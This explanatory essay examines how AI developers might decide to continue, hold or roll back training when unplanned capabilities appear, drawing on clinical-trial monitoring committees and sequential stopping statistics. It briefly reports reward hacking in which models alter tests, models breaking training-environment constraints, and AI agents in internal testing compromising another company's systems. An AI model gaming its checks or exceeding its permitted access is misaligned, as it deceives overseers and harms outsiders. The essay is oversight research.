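# Stopping rules for unexpected capabilities during AI development runs

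## What must be decided when a model can do something nobody planned

An unexpected capability is an ability that appears in an AI model during training or testing and that its developer did not aim for, or that exceeds the developer's recorded forecast. Someone at the company then has to decide whether to continue, investigate further or stop. This is hard because the ability may be very valuable and also make serious harm possible, and because there is usually little evidence about it when the decision has to be made. Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem since the 1960s. Halfway through a drug trial, the results may suggest that the drug works far better than anyone hoped, or that it is killing people. Researchers running large trials began giving these interim results to a separate committee, which follows rules agreed beforehand. AI developers could adopt much of this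 practice, but not all of it, because the risks of a training run fall on different people than those of a trial.

### From first training to release

A development run is one course of training an AI model and the tests staff run on it during that training. The model is a neural network, a very long list of numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Training adjusts these numbers.

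In the first stage, pretraining, the developer has the network repeatedly predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing and computer code, and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the errors. The developer doesn't specify which skills the network should learn. It gains some chemistry and some programming because both help it predict what comes next. This is one reason developers cannot work out a model's abilities from the task they trained it on.

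Post-training then turns the raw predictor into something people can use. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader (often another program) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a growing share of progress comes from post-training, although more computing power in pretraining still helps. So a developer who tests carefully after pretraining but less carefully later may miss abilities that appear during post-training.

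During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model that staff can test or return to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview calls them "snapshots" and also describes a "helpful only" version, which lacks the usual safeguards. Such a version is useful for a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do when it tries rather than what it tends to do. If a model refuses a dangerous request, testers still don't know whether it could have complied. They therefore work on elicitation, which uses tools, prompts and extra training to bring out a model's full ability.

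Developers must decide how often to test. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, advised them to study weaker models first, try to forecast the results of the planned run, and then test at regular intervals during it. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) instead recommends testing after each increase in computing power, data or model size, and letting computing power grow no more than about threefold between tests.

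After some of this testing, the developer's staff start to use the model, typically for programming and research, and often with access to the company's systems. Release to outsiders comes last and can mean a few chosen partners or the public. Shevlane and colleagues recommended widening access gradually as evidence of safety builds up. The stages overlap, since staff may be using an early version while others are still training and testing a later one.

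### Three kinds of surprise

Developers list the abilities they plan to test for, but sometimes a model turns out to have one that nobody listed. The list that Shevlane and colleagues published in 2023 had nine entries, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and a model's ability to spread copies of itself. An unlisted ability has no test, no forecast and no capability threshold, which is a level of ability, set in advance in a developer's policy, that triggers a review or safeguards. Staff have to notice the ability some other way and then work out what it means while the run is going.

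In other cases the ability is on the list and the tests exist, but the score comes in far above the forecast, or a year early. The forecast has to be written down for this kind of surprise to be recognized reliably, because people easily believe afterwards that they saw the result coming. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), which surveys research on how abilities form during training, argues that a dangerous skill is far harder to manage when it appears suddenly than when it grows predictably. The review proposes that future research link each class of ability to the pretraining loss, a running measure of how badly the model predicts text, so that staff could expect the ability once the loss fell to a certain level. This was not yet a working method in 2025.

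Some unexpected behaviour is unwanted. The usual example is reward hacking, which means earning a high training score without doing the intended task. A model rewarded whenever a program passes its tests might learn to alter the tests. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this as satisfying the letter of a task without solving it as desired. Here the developer is surprised by something the model tends to do. That makes the decision easier in one respect, since the behaviour has little value worth preserving and the obvious course is to repair the training.

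But bad behaviour and a new ability can appear together. *AI Finds A Way* also covers models that learn to break the intended constraints of their training environment in ways their developers had thought impossible. Breaking a constraint takes skill, so one incident may reveal both a behaviour to correct and an ability nobody expected. Staff who have corrected the behaviour still have to decide what to do about the ability.

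An unlisted or early ability can be both valuable and dangerous, because most abilities serve whatever purpose the user has. The clearest example is skill at finding software flaws, which maintainers can use to repair a system and attackers can use to break into it. Anthropic gave this dual use as the main reason for keeping Claude Mythos Preview from general release.

A developer may be able to train only the useful half of a capability, to some extent. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes promising attempts to remove harmful knowledge from pretraining data. These may work better against complex harms, such as help with developing weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text, and the datasets are so large that nobody can be sure of having removed everything. The update notes that researchers remain uncertain how particular features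 of the data and the training produce new abilities. Filtering looks especially weak for knowledge of software flaws, because a good programmer has to know how programs fail.

### What the developer can do

The developer has six broad responses, which run roughly from mildest to strongest:

1. Continue the run as planned.
2. Continue, but with more testing, so that staff learn how strong the ability is and where it came from.
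3. Restrict use: keep the model or the finding, but limit who may use it and for what.
4. Hold, a temporary stop with stated conditions for resuming.
5. Roll back to an earlier checkpoint and train again from there, normally after changing whatever caused the trouble.
6. Abandon the run, and perhaps delete the model.

The order is only approximate, because rolling back two days of training may disrupt a project less than a month's hold. Responses can also be combined. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that a developer with worrying results could study the cause, change the data or the training tasks, or settle for a smaller and weaker model. A hold gives staff time for any of these. Developers do use the stronger options. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had rolled back training of Mythos Preview in February after finding reward hacking, and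 had frozen some of its reinforcement learning environments in April.

A hold needs clear conditions for when it starts and when it ends. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company for committing to "pause development when necessary" without specifying what would trigger the pause. Such a promise is nearly impossible to break, since the company also judges when a pause is necessary. A hold is easier to honour if the developer has planned for it. Shevlane and colleagues advised companies to have other useful work ready for the idle computers, and to avoid promising customers and investors a firm release date for a particular model.

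Stopping training, stopping internal use and withholding release are separate decisions. Stopping training keeps the model from becoming more capable, but staff can still use the last checkpoint, which keeps the abilities it already has. Stopping internal use protects the company's own systems from the model's mistakes, but training can continue. Withholding release keeps outsiders from misusing the model but doesn't prevent harm that starts inside the company. Anthropic made at least two of these decisions at different times for Mythos Preview. It held a 24-hour review before opening an early version to wide internal use in February 2026, and in April it announced that it would not release the model generally. A developer that says only that it has not released a model has therefore not said whether it has stopped training or using it.

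### The committee that sees the results first

In a typical large drug trial, researchers randomly assign each patient to the new treatment or a comparison treatment, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which, a practice called blinding. While the trial continues, the sponsor (the company or public body running it) should not see results broken down by treatment either. Somebody has to see them, though, because otherwise a harmful drug could go on harming people until the planned end of the trial.

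That job falls to a data monitoring committee (DMC). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) defines a DMC as a group with relevant expertise that regularly reviews a trial's accumulating data and recommends whether to continue, modify or stop. The sponsor or the trial's steering committee appoints the members, mostly doctors in the field and people experienced in running trials, with at least one biostatistician. They work under a charter that sets the committee's membership, data, meetings and possible recommendations before any results come in. At each interim look (an analysis before the planned end of the trial), the members compare the groups, often using a stopping boundary, which is the strength of evidence at which they would recommend ending the trial. Apart from the statisticians who prepare the figures,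 they are often the only people who see both the benefits and the harms by treatment group.

The FDA wants the same committee to weigh a treatment's safety data against the evidence that it works, because a side effect that would be unacceptable in a headache pill may be acceptable in a cancer drug. A model ability that is both valuable and dangerous needs the same kind of review, with one team weighing the impressive scores against the alarming ones.

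The arrangement grew out of the Coronary Drug Project, an American trial that began enrolling patients in 1965 and compared five drugs with a placebo in 8,341 people who had survived a heart attack. The National Heart Institute was unsure how best to oversee such a large trial, so it commissioned a study of how to organise them, which a group led by Bernard Greenberg delivered in 1967. *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (DeMets, Furberg and Friedman, 2006) quotes the Greenberg Report as calling a board of senior scientists from outside the trial "almost essential" and requiring a mechanism for early termination. According to the FDA's history of the recommendation, the reason was that people closely involved in designing and running a trial could not be expected to be fully objective about its interim data.

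Independent monitoring developed gradually. Until 1968, the project's investigators saw the outcomes as they accumulated. In April of that year, its policy board advised no longer showing them the outcomes and setting up a safety monitoring committee. The committee's first members were nearly all insiders, with one statistician from outside the study. Other outsiders joined later, and today's stricter rules on committee independence came after that.

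None of this assumes that researchers are dishonest. Ellenberg, Fleming and DeMets (2019) explain in *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* that doctors who know one treatment is ahead may hesitate to enrol patients who could receive the other. A sponsor that sees a weak result on the trial's main measure and a strong one on a secondary measure may want to swap the two. An AI company with a worrying safety result and a strong coding result faces a similar temptation.

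A data monitoring committee (DMC) makes recommendations, but the trial's sponsor makes the final decision. *Data monitoring committees* (Fleming, DeMets and colleagues, 2017) also describes the role as advisory. DMCs most often recommend continuing the trial as designed, and US regulations require a DMC only for certain emergency trials that enrol patients without their consent. Still, a sponsor that rejects a warning knows what the warning was, and the FDA asks sponsors to report every safety recommendation, which makes it more awkward to ignore one quietly.

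### How far the comparison goes

The developer is in roughly the same position as the sponsor in a clinical trial, and a capability evaluation on a checkpoint serves much of the same purpose as an interim look at the trial's data. The evaluation has the advantage that staff can test the same checkpoint again next month with better elicitation, or return to it and train differently, whereas a doctor cannot return a patient to her condition before the drug.

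The comparison with drug trials fails on who bears the risk. Trial participants normally join after hearing about the risks, and they may benefit from the treatment. In a development run, the model corresponds to the drug, but there is no equivalent of the patient. The people at risk are mostly outsiders who agreed to nothing, and they can be harmed before any release. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recounts how AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and testing compromised parts of another company's systems in 2026. A DMC can count the deaths in each treatment group, but anyone overseeing a development run has mainly test scores, and must infer from them harms that may not have happened yet, to people who are not in the data.

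| Part | In a clinical trial | In a development run | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Runs the trial and takes the final decision | The developer, which does the same | Yes |
| Committee | Independent DMC, with access to results that the sponsor does not see | No standard equivalent; the developer's own staff normally see the results first | **No** |
| Interim look | Planned comparison of treatment groups | Capability evaluation on a checkpoint, usually without a randomly assigned comparison group | Partly |
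| Participants | Volunteers who take the treatment and may benefit from it | None; the model corresponds to the drug | **No** |
| People at risk | Chiefly the participants, whose outcomes the committee can count | Chiefly outsiders who gave no consent and whose harms the tests do not record | **No** |

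## How trials set the evidence needed to stop early

A data monitoring committee reviews a trial's results several times before the end, and each review adds to the chance that a useless drug will seem effective. Statisticians therefore set the stopping boundary, the evidence needed to stop early, for every review before the trial starts. An AI developer who tests one checkpoint after another has the same problem.

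### Why repeated looks mislead

Most trials reduce the comparison between two groups to a single number, the z-score, which is the difference between the groups divided by the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce. If the drug does nothing, z is above 1.96 or below −1.96 in 5% of trials, and researchers conventionally call a result that extreme statistically significant. They often report the result as a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if the drug does nothing. A z of 1.96 corresponds to p = 0.05.

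The 5% chance of a false positive applies only to a single test. If a committee tests a useless drug after each fifth of the data and stops the first time z passes 1.96, it has about a 14% chance of announcing an effect that doesn't exist.

If the five tests were independent, the chance would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. But each look includes all the data from the looks before it. Write X₁ to X₅ for the z-scores of the five separate batches of data. The z-score at look k, using everything so far, is

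z_k = (X₁ + … + X_k) / √k

and the correlation between an earlier look j and a later look k is √(j/k). That is 0.71 for the first and second looks and 0.89 for the fourth and fifth, so a later look often just repeats an earlier verdict. No neat formula gives the chance that all five z-scores stay within 1.96, but numerical integration puts it at 85.8%. The other 14.2% is the chance of a false finding: 5.0% at the first look, then a further 3.3%, 2.4%, 1.9% and 1.6%. Each extra look adds less than the one before, but the total keeps growing. It reaches 19% with ten looks and 32% with fifty.

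*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) illustrates the problem with a simulated trial in which both treatments succeed 30% of the time. The difference between the groups isn't significant with 142 patients in each, but adding one more patient to each makes it significant, with 45 successes against 29 (p = 0.042). At the planned end of the trial the gap is again 16 patients, but the groups are much larger and p is 0.212. A committee that used the ordinary 5% cutoff at every interim analysis would have stopped even sooner, a fifth of the way through.

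### Three ways to divide up the 5%

*Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* traces the theory of sequential testing to Abraham Wald, who in 1945 described a test that continues until the evidence settles the question one way or the other. Manufacturers used it for quality control during the Second World War. Medical researchers never widely adopted it, possibly because a trial run this way might never end. Later statisticians set a maximum trial size and planned a few looks at the data, which is called a group sequential design.

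The designer of such a trial must choose a cutoff for each look so that a useless drug has only a 5% chance of crossing any of them. With five looks, there are five cutoffs to choose and only this one condition to meet, so many sets of cutoffs work. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes the two classic solutions. Stuart Pocock used the same cutoff at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming started with a very high cutoff and lowered it in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data collected. For five equally spaced looks, their cutoff at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k).

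A third solution, the Haybittle–Peto boundary, is easier to remember. The committee needs a z of 3 to stop the trial at any interim look, and the final analysis uses the ordinary 1.96. A useless drug has a 0.27% chance of reaching 3 at any one look, so four interim looks can add at most about one percentage point to the 5% false-positive rate. Ciolino and colleagues give a stricter version that requires p below 0.001 at the interim looks, which adds even less.

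| Look | Share of data | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 40% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 60% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 100% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 1.96 |
| Chance of a false finding | | 14.2% | 5% | 5% | Slightly over 5% |

Pocock's boundary makes it much easier to stop early, but it requires stronger evidence at the final analysis. A trial that finishes with a z of 2.2 succeeds under O'Brien–Fleming but fails under Pocock. Because of this stricter final test, a Pocock trial has to plan for more patients. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials*, which reanalyses a trial in multiple myeloma (a blood cancer), gives the required number as 838 patients with a Pocock-type rule and 702 with an O'Brien–Fleming-type one.

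For a trial of a new drug, the O'Brien–Fleming approach usually seems the better choice. Early results fluctuate, and its boundary is nearly impossible to cross at the first look, so the committee won't act on them unless the effect is enormous. Pocock's approach makes more sense where a few months' delay would do serious harm.

### When the looks don't come on schedule

The original boundaries assume a fixed number of evenly spaced looks, but committees meet when their members are free, and deaths or heart attacks occur at irregular times. Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this with the spending function, α(t), which sets how much of the permitted error the committee may have used by the time it has a fraction t of the planned data.

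The version that imitates O'Brien–Fleming is

α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z_{α/2} / √t)

Here α is the total error allowed in one direction, usually 2.5%. Φ(x) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below x, and z_{α/2} is the point with α/2 of the distribution above it, which is 2.24 when α is 2.5%. The committee may use up to 0.0007% by a quarter of the way through, 0.15% by halfway, 0.97% by three quarters and the full 2.5% by the end. A Pocock-like function, α(t) = α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t), allows much more error early on, with up to 0.89% by the first quarter and 1.55% by halfway.

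The trial's statisticians turn the budget into cutoffs one look at a time. At the first look, they choose the cutoff that a useless drug would cross with probability α(t₁). At the second, they choose the cutoff so that a useless drug's chance of crossing for the first time at that look is α(t₂) − α(t₁), and so on. Each calculation uses only the looks so far. If a meeting planned for the halfway point slips to 53%, the statisticians put 0.53 into the formula, get 0.21% instead of 0.15%, and adjust the cutoff.

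*Adaptive designs in critical care trials* notes that designers using this method don't strictly have to fix the number or timing of looks in advance, though they normally state what they expect. However, the formula doesn't account for looks scheduled because of the results, so the guarantee no longer holds if a committee calls an extra meeting when the drug seems to be doing well.

A Brazilian trial of mechanical clot removal after stroke, described by Ciolino and colleagues, shows how much the choice of function matters. Its investigators planned looks at 25%, 50% and 75% of 690 patients and chose a function that made it fairly easy to stop early. The trial stopped at the first look, when results from 174 patients gave an odds ratio of 2.24 in favour of clot removal (p = 0.004). An O'Brien–Fleming-type function would have required a p-value of roughly 0.00002 at that look, so the trial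 would have continued. In this case the early result held up, with an odds ratio of 2.28 among all 221 patients who had joined by the time enrolment ended.

### One trial under two rules

A hypothetical trial randomly assigns equal numbers of patients to a new heart drug or a placebo, and plans to continue until 400 of them have died. That gives it about a 90% chance of detecting a drug that cuts deaths by 28%. The committee checks the results after 100, 200 and 300 deaths. If the drug does nothing, each death is equally likely to occur in either group, and z is roughly the difference in deaths between the groups divided by the square root of the total number of deaths.

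The cutoffs can come from a real protocol with looks at the same fractions, *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety* of chloroquine and two other treatments. Its O'Brien–Fleming-type cutoffs are 4.33, 2.96 and 2.36, and its Pocock-type cutoffs are 2.37, 2.37 and 2.36. The same functions give 2.01 and 2.35 for the final analysis. Here they are as the gap in deaths that the committee would need to see, alongside some invented results:

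| Deaths so far | Placebo | Drug | Gap | Gap needed, Pocock type | Gap needed, O'Brien–Fleming type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 | 37 | 26 | 24 (**stop**) | 44 |
| 200 | 117 | 83 | 34 | 34 | 42 |
| 300 | 171 | 129 | 42 | 42 | 42 (**stop**) |
| 400 | – | – | – | 48 | 42 |

With the Pocock-type rule, the committee recommends stopping at the first look, when the drug seems to have cut deaths by 41%. With the O'Brien–Fleming-type rule, it waits until the third look, when the apparent cut is 25%. As the last column shows, the O'Brien–Fleming-type rule requires a lead of a little over 40 deaths, almost regardless of when that lead appears.

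If the drug works, waiting leads to avoidable deaths. Between the first look and the third, 108 patients died on placebo and 92 on the drug, and some of those 108 might have lived if the trial had ended at the first look and everyone had received the drug. But the committee that stopped at 100 deaths has a much less certain estimate of the benefit and knows less about side effects. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), published by the FDA, is a draft from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common guidelines. It advises against looking so early that a stopped trial would leave too few patients, or too short a follow-up, to judge safety.

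The committee doesn't have to stop a trial when the results cross a boundary. Ciolino and colleagues recommend treating interim analyses as one tool among several, generally not as binding instructions. A committee might well continue the trial past the benefit boundary because it is worried about the drug's effect on the liver. Continuing doesn't raise the chance of a false claim of benefit, but stopping for benefit before reaching the boundary would.

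### Stopping because success is unlikely

Committees also stop trials for futility, when a trial has little chance of showing a benefit even if it runs to the end. The usual measure is conditional power, the probability of a significant final result given the data so far and some assumption about the remaining patients.

Suppose the heart trial had gone differently, with 104 deaths on placebo and 96 on the drug at the halfway look. The gap is 8. To succeed at the end under the O'Brien–Fleming-type rule it has to be 42, so the next 200 deaths must add at least 34. By chance alone, the gap over 200 deaths has a standard deviation of √200, or about 14. If the drug does nothing, the trial has about a 1% chance of making up the ground. If the trend so far continues, the chance is about 4%. If the drug really does cut deaths by 28%, as its designers hoped, the chance is still about 50%. (These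 figures ignore the possibility of success at the third look, which would raise them slightly.)

So the answer depends heavily on the assumed effect. Ciolino and colleagues report that trials typically count as futile when conditional power falls below 10% or 20%. The heart trial's conditional power is well below that threshold if the current trend continues, but well above it if the remaining patients benefit as much as originally hoped. A committee that keeps assuming the hoped-for effect after disappointing data will hardly ever stop a trial, while one that uses only the current trend may abandon a good drug after a bad start.

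The SHINE trial of intensive glucose control after stroke used futility boundaries instead. It stopped after its fourth planned interim analysis, with 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients enrolled. Of the patients on intensive control, 20.5% had a good outcome, compared with 21.6% on standard care. Continuing would have exposed more patients to a demanding treatment, with almost no chance that the trial would show a benefit.

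Stopping for futility cannot create a false claim of benefit, but it can cause a useful treatment to be abandoned. The choice of boundary affects this risk too. In the myeloma reanalysis, the trial stops for futility at its second look under the Pocock-type rule, after 335 of a planned 503 events (cases of the disease progressing, or deaths), but continues under the O'Brien–Fleming-type rule. The E20 draft recommends making futility rules nonbinding, so that the committee can continue a trial for a good reason without raising the chance of a false positive. Some designers prefer binding rules because they allow a slightly looser cutoff for benefit, but that cutoff is no longer valid if the committee overrides the futility rule.

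### Why harm needs less proof

According to the FDA's 2024 draft, the statistical standard for stopping a trial over harm is usually less rigorous than the one for stopping over benefit. The chloroquine protocol, for example, uses its Pocock-type cutoffs for serious side effects and its O'Brien–Fleming-type cutoffs for benefit. If the heart trial applied the same pair of cutoffs to deaths, its committee would need to see 72 deaths on placebo and 28 on the drug to stop for benefit at the first look, but 62 on the drug and 38 on placebo would be enough to stop for harm.

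Stopping for benefit requires stronger evidence than stopping for harm because a mistake has more serious consequences. After a trial stops for benefit, doctors usually start giving the drug to many more people, perhaps for decades, and researchers find it hard to run another trial against placebo. After a trial stops for harm, patients go on getting the care they would have had anyway. Nobody needs to prove that a new drug is dangerous in order not to use it. Similarly, according to the protocol, proving definitive harm is not the aim of the study.

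A lower bar brings more false alarms. The FDA warns that repeated looks at the data can produce false findings of harm as well as of benefit. A committee also watches many kinds of side effect at once, so some will look alarming by chance. Stopping boundaries for harm work best when investigators name the harm beforehand. In a large trial of hormone replacement therapy, for example, the investigators set up specific monitoring for breast cancer. Effects that nobody planned to measure are harder to handle, and committees rely more on judgement for these than they do for planned measurements.

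The FDA makes an exception to the lower bar when the drug also seems to be working on the trial's main measure. The committee may then need to establish the harm more definitively before acting. Suppose the heart drug is preventing deaths but may be causing strokes. Whether patients should take it depends on how many strokes it causes for each death it prevents, and the committee would not learn this if it stopped the trial at the first sign of harm. Continuing the trial gives a better estimate, although some participants may have strokes in the meantime.

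This exception comes closest to the problem of an AI capability that is both valuable and dangerous, and a developer could easily abuse it. Some benefit will nearly always be emerging, so the developer could nearly always claim a need to continue in order to measure the harm better. But wanting a more precise measurement is a poor argument for more training, because a developer can keep testing a saved checkpoint during a hold, whereas a trial committee can learn more about strokes only by continuing to give people the drug.

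### Do early stops exaggerate the benefit?

In the invented heart trial, the apparent benefit shrank from 41% to 25% between the first look and the third. Real trials that stop early also tend to overstate the benefit. Suppose a drug truly cuts deaths by 25%. Under the Pocock-type rule, about one such trial in five would stop at the first look because of lucky early results, and all of them would report a cut of at least 39%, because nothing smaller crosses the boundary. Under the O'Brien–Fleming type, only about one in 500 would stop that early, but those few would overstate the benefit even more.

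*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) measured the exaggeration in real trials. It compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 that had not, matched across the same 63 questions. The reviewers who judged whether trials were similar enough to compare could not see the results. A relative risk of 0.8 means that the treated group had 20% fewer bad outcomes. For each question, the study divided the relative risk in the stopped trials by the relative risk in the others, so a ratio of 1 would have meant no difference.

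The average ratio was 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.77. At that ratio, if ordinary trials showed a 20% reduction in risk, trials stopped early would on average show 43%, and if ordinary trials showed no reduction, the stopped trials would show 29%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the ordinary trials taken together showed no significant benefit. The gap was largest for stopped trials with fewer than 500 events, meaning deaths, heart attacks or whatever outcome the trial was counting. Having a formal stopping rule made no significant difference to the gap once the analysis accounted for the number of events.

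Several prominent statisticians thought the comparison was badly flawed. Scott Berry, Bradley Carlin and Jason Connor (2010), in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, likened it to waiting to see which patients in a trial do well and then putting them in the treatment group. A trial stops early because its results are unusually good, so grouping trials by whether they stopped early partly groups them by result, and some gap would appear even if every trial were sound.

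Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes added that bias is a property of a whole procedure, and that it makes no sense to apply the term to a subset of trials chosen by their results. They held that the bias is negligible across all trials run under a good stopping rule, including those that go to the end. They argued that a reviewer who leaves out the trials that stopped early creates a bias by removing the lucky results and keeping the unlucky ones.

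Edward Korn, Boris Freidlin and Margaret Mooney of the US National Cancer Institute checked some of the matching. One trial of the breast cancer drug trastuzumab had stopped early with a hazard ratio of 0.48, meaning the risk of relapse or death at any given time was about half as high with the drug. The three ordinary trials matched with it gave a relative risk of 0.80, which makes the early result seem inflated, but two of them had enrolled women whose cancer had already spread. The only comparable trial gave 0.42, a slightly larger benefit than in the trial that stopped early.

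Bassler's team replied that the stopped trials would ideally be compared with trials that had no provision for stopping early, but that this is rarely possible. They pointed to a second analysis that compared the stopped trials with all trials, including the stopped ones, and gave a ratio of 0.85. They also found a ratio of 0.75 for cancer and blood disease trials as a group, so a few reassuring examples weren't conclusive.

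The 0.71 is probably too pessimistic, because it leaves the luckiest trials out of the comparison, and the remaining trials understate the true benefit. The 0.85 may err the other way, since each stopped trial helps to set the standard it is judged by, and published trials tend to be the successful ones. The statisticians are right that a sound boundary keeps the average error small across all trials, but a doctor who reads one stopped trial is seeing a result that was reported early because it was extreme. She should expect the true benefit to be smaller. Goodman and his colleagues accept this for single trials and recommend shrinking the estimate. Susan Ellenberg, David DeMets and Thomas Fleming also agree that stopped trials tend to overestimate the benefit, and they want researchers to use existing correction methods more often.

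The remaining disagreement is about ethics. Ellenberg and her colleagues object to continuing to randomise patients just to get a more precise estimate once a treatment is clearly saving lives. Bassler's team consider it ethically problematic to stop with fewer than about 500 events when an accurate estimate matters, for instance because the new treatment has serious side effects or good alternatives exist. Both positions seem reasonable, and a committee would do well to decide which applies to its trial before it sees any results.

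An AI developer who puts a run on hold because of one startling test score has also picked out a result because it was extreme. If staff repeat the same test on the same checkpoint, they should expect a somewhat lower score, unless they improve the elicitation. The developer therefore has reason to repeat the test before judging how strong the ability is, but not to delay the hold, because a hold, like a stop for harm, needs less proof.

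### Where the official guidance stands

In February 2024, the FDA issued draft guidance on monitoring committees to replace guidance from 2006. In August 2026, *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*, from the research-services company Advarra, still described the draft as neither final nor in effect. Even a final version would be mostly advice, since FDA guidance generally doesn't bind companies.

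The ICH Assembly endorsed E20 for public consultation on 25 June 2025, and the FDA released it for comment that September. Drug companies mostly welcomed it. Their main complaint, according to *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026), was that they would have to work harder to justify a trial with planned changes than one without. *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (Swissmedic, 2026) records that the Assembly met in June 2026 and adopted one final guideline, an annex on good clinical practice. The Assembly was due to meet again on 17 and 18 November. *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* (RAPS) reports a 19 November announcement that the council had adopted a guideline on how long drugs keep, but there is no confirmation that E20 is final.

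E20 asks companies to plan boundaries that control false positives and to correct their estimates for early stopping, but it lets them choose the statistical method. It covers only changes planned before the trial began, so it doesn't apply when a committee proposes a change because of an unexpected interim result.

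## How monitoring committees handle effects nobody planned to measure

A stopping boundary covers only the outcome its designers wrote it for, usually the trial's primary outcome, which is the main measure of success that the investigators name in advance. But the monitoring committee also sees deaths, hospital stays, side effects and the results for particular groups of patients, and any of these may show something striking that nobody planned for. The committee then has no agreed cutoff. It also has good reason to doubt such a result, because a trial of a useless drug with ten unrelated outcomes has a 40% chance of a statistically significant result on at least one of them.

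Many of the best-documented cases come from heart medicine, where trials are large and investigators count deaths.

### A drug that failed its main test and seemed to save lives

Carvedilol is a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart. In the early 1990s, researchers knew that beta-blockers could relieve the symptoms of chronic heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, but not whether they helped patients live longer. *The effect of carvedilol on morbidity and mortality* (1996) reports on an American programme that gave 696 patients carvedilol and 398 a placebo, on top of their usual drugs. The investigators divided the patients among four protocols according to how well they could exercise, and planned to follow them for six months, or twelve if their heart failure was mild.

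Sensible Medicine's *Can Data Just Speak for Itself?* describes four carvedilol trials, three of which aimed to show that the drug improved exercise tolerance and failed. Survival was neither a primary nor a secondary outcome, but 31 patients on placebo (7.8%) had died, compared with 22 on carvedilol (3.2%). Carvedilol reduced the risk of death by an estimated 65% (95% confidence interval 39% to 80%, p < 0.001). The monitoring board recommended ending the programme early.

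That recommendation is easy to defend. Patients on placebo were dying at more than twice the rate of those on the drug, and the board could hardly ask them to continue just to settle a statistical question. The FDA, however, had to decide whether the evidence justified selling the drug, and in May 1996 its panel of outside advisers concluded that it did not.

The statistician Lemuel Moyé argued against approval. A trial has a fixed allowance for false positives, usually 5%, and in his view these trials had used all of theirs on exercise tolerance. He concluded that a low p-value for deaths didn't have its usual meaning and that the finding was likely to be false. The investigators replied, in effect, that a large drop in deaths was too important to ignore. One reader of the Sensible Medicine article sided with them, comparing the finding to evidence against a second suspect, which doesn't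 get weaker because the police arrested someone else first.

The panel met again in February 1997 with more practising doctors on it and voted 8 to 2 for approval, according to BioCentury's *Cardiovascular panel relents* (1997). The drug did work in a later trial of sicker patients. *Effect of carvedilol on survival in severe chronic heart failure* reports 190 deaths on placebo and 130 on carvedilol, a 35% reduction in risk.

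Moyé's rule seems too strict for deaths. Every monitoring committee watches deaths whatever the trial is for, so nobody had to search through dozens of outcomes to find this effect. But he was right to distrust its size. The programme had recorded only 53 deaths, and the later estimate was little more than half the first, although differences between the patients may explain some of the gap.

### Three benefits that disappeared

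ELITE, the first trial of losartan in elderly patients with heart failure, compared it with captopril, an older drug, to see which did less harm to the kidneys. In the trial, 4.8% of patients on losartan died, compared with 8.7% on captopril, a 46% reduction in risk (p = 0.035). "We were all surprised," the trial's investigators recalled in The Scientist's *Heart Disease*. The finding was based on 49 deaths, as The Hospitalist notes, and the confidence interval for the reduction ran from 5% to 69%, so the data were compatible with almost no benefit.

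The investigators then ran a larger trial, ELITE II, with survival as its primary outcome. *Effect of losartan compared with captopril on mortality* (Pitt, Poole-Wilson and colleagues, 2000) reports the results for its 3,152 patients. The yearly death rate was 11.7% on losartan and 10.4% on captopril. The difference wasn't significant, but this time it favored captopril. Patients tolerated losartan better, with 9.7% stopping because of side effects compared with 14.7% on captopril. Pitt and colleagues concluded that doctors should keep prescribing drugs like captopril first and use losartan for patients who couldn't take them.

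Amlodipine is a more troubling case, because the first result looked much stronger. In the PRAISE trial, 1,153 patients with severe heart failure received either amlodipine or a placebo. Amlodipine made no significant difference to the primary outcome, which combined deaths with hospital stays for serious heart trouble. The investigators had planned to analyze separately the patients whose heart failure came from blocked arteries and those whose heart failure had another cause. In the second group, amlodipine cut the risk of death by 46%, with a p-value below 0.001.

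*Effect of amlodipine on the survival of patients* (2013) reports PRAISE-2, a trial that enrolled 1,654 patients of exactly the kind who had seemed to benefit from amlodipine. There were 278 deaths on amlodipine and 262 on placebo, so the benefit did not reappear, even though the subgroup that had suggested it was planned and had a very low p-value. The paper urges "great caution" over striking benefits in subgroups, or in trials that weren't designed mainly to look for them.

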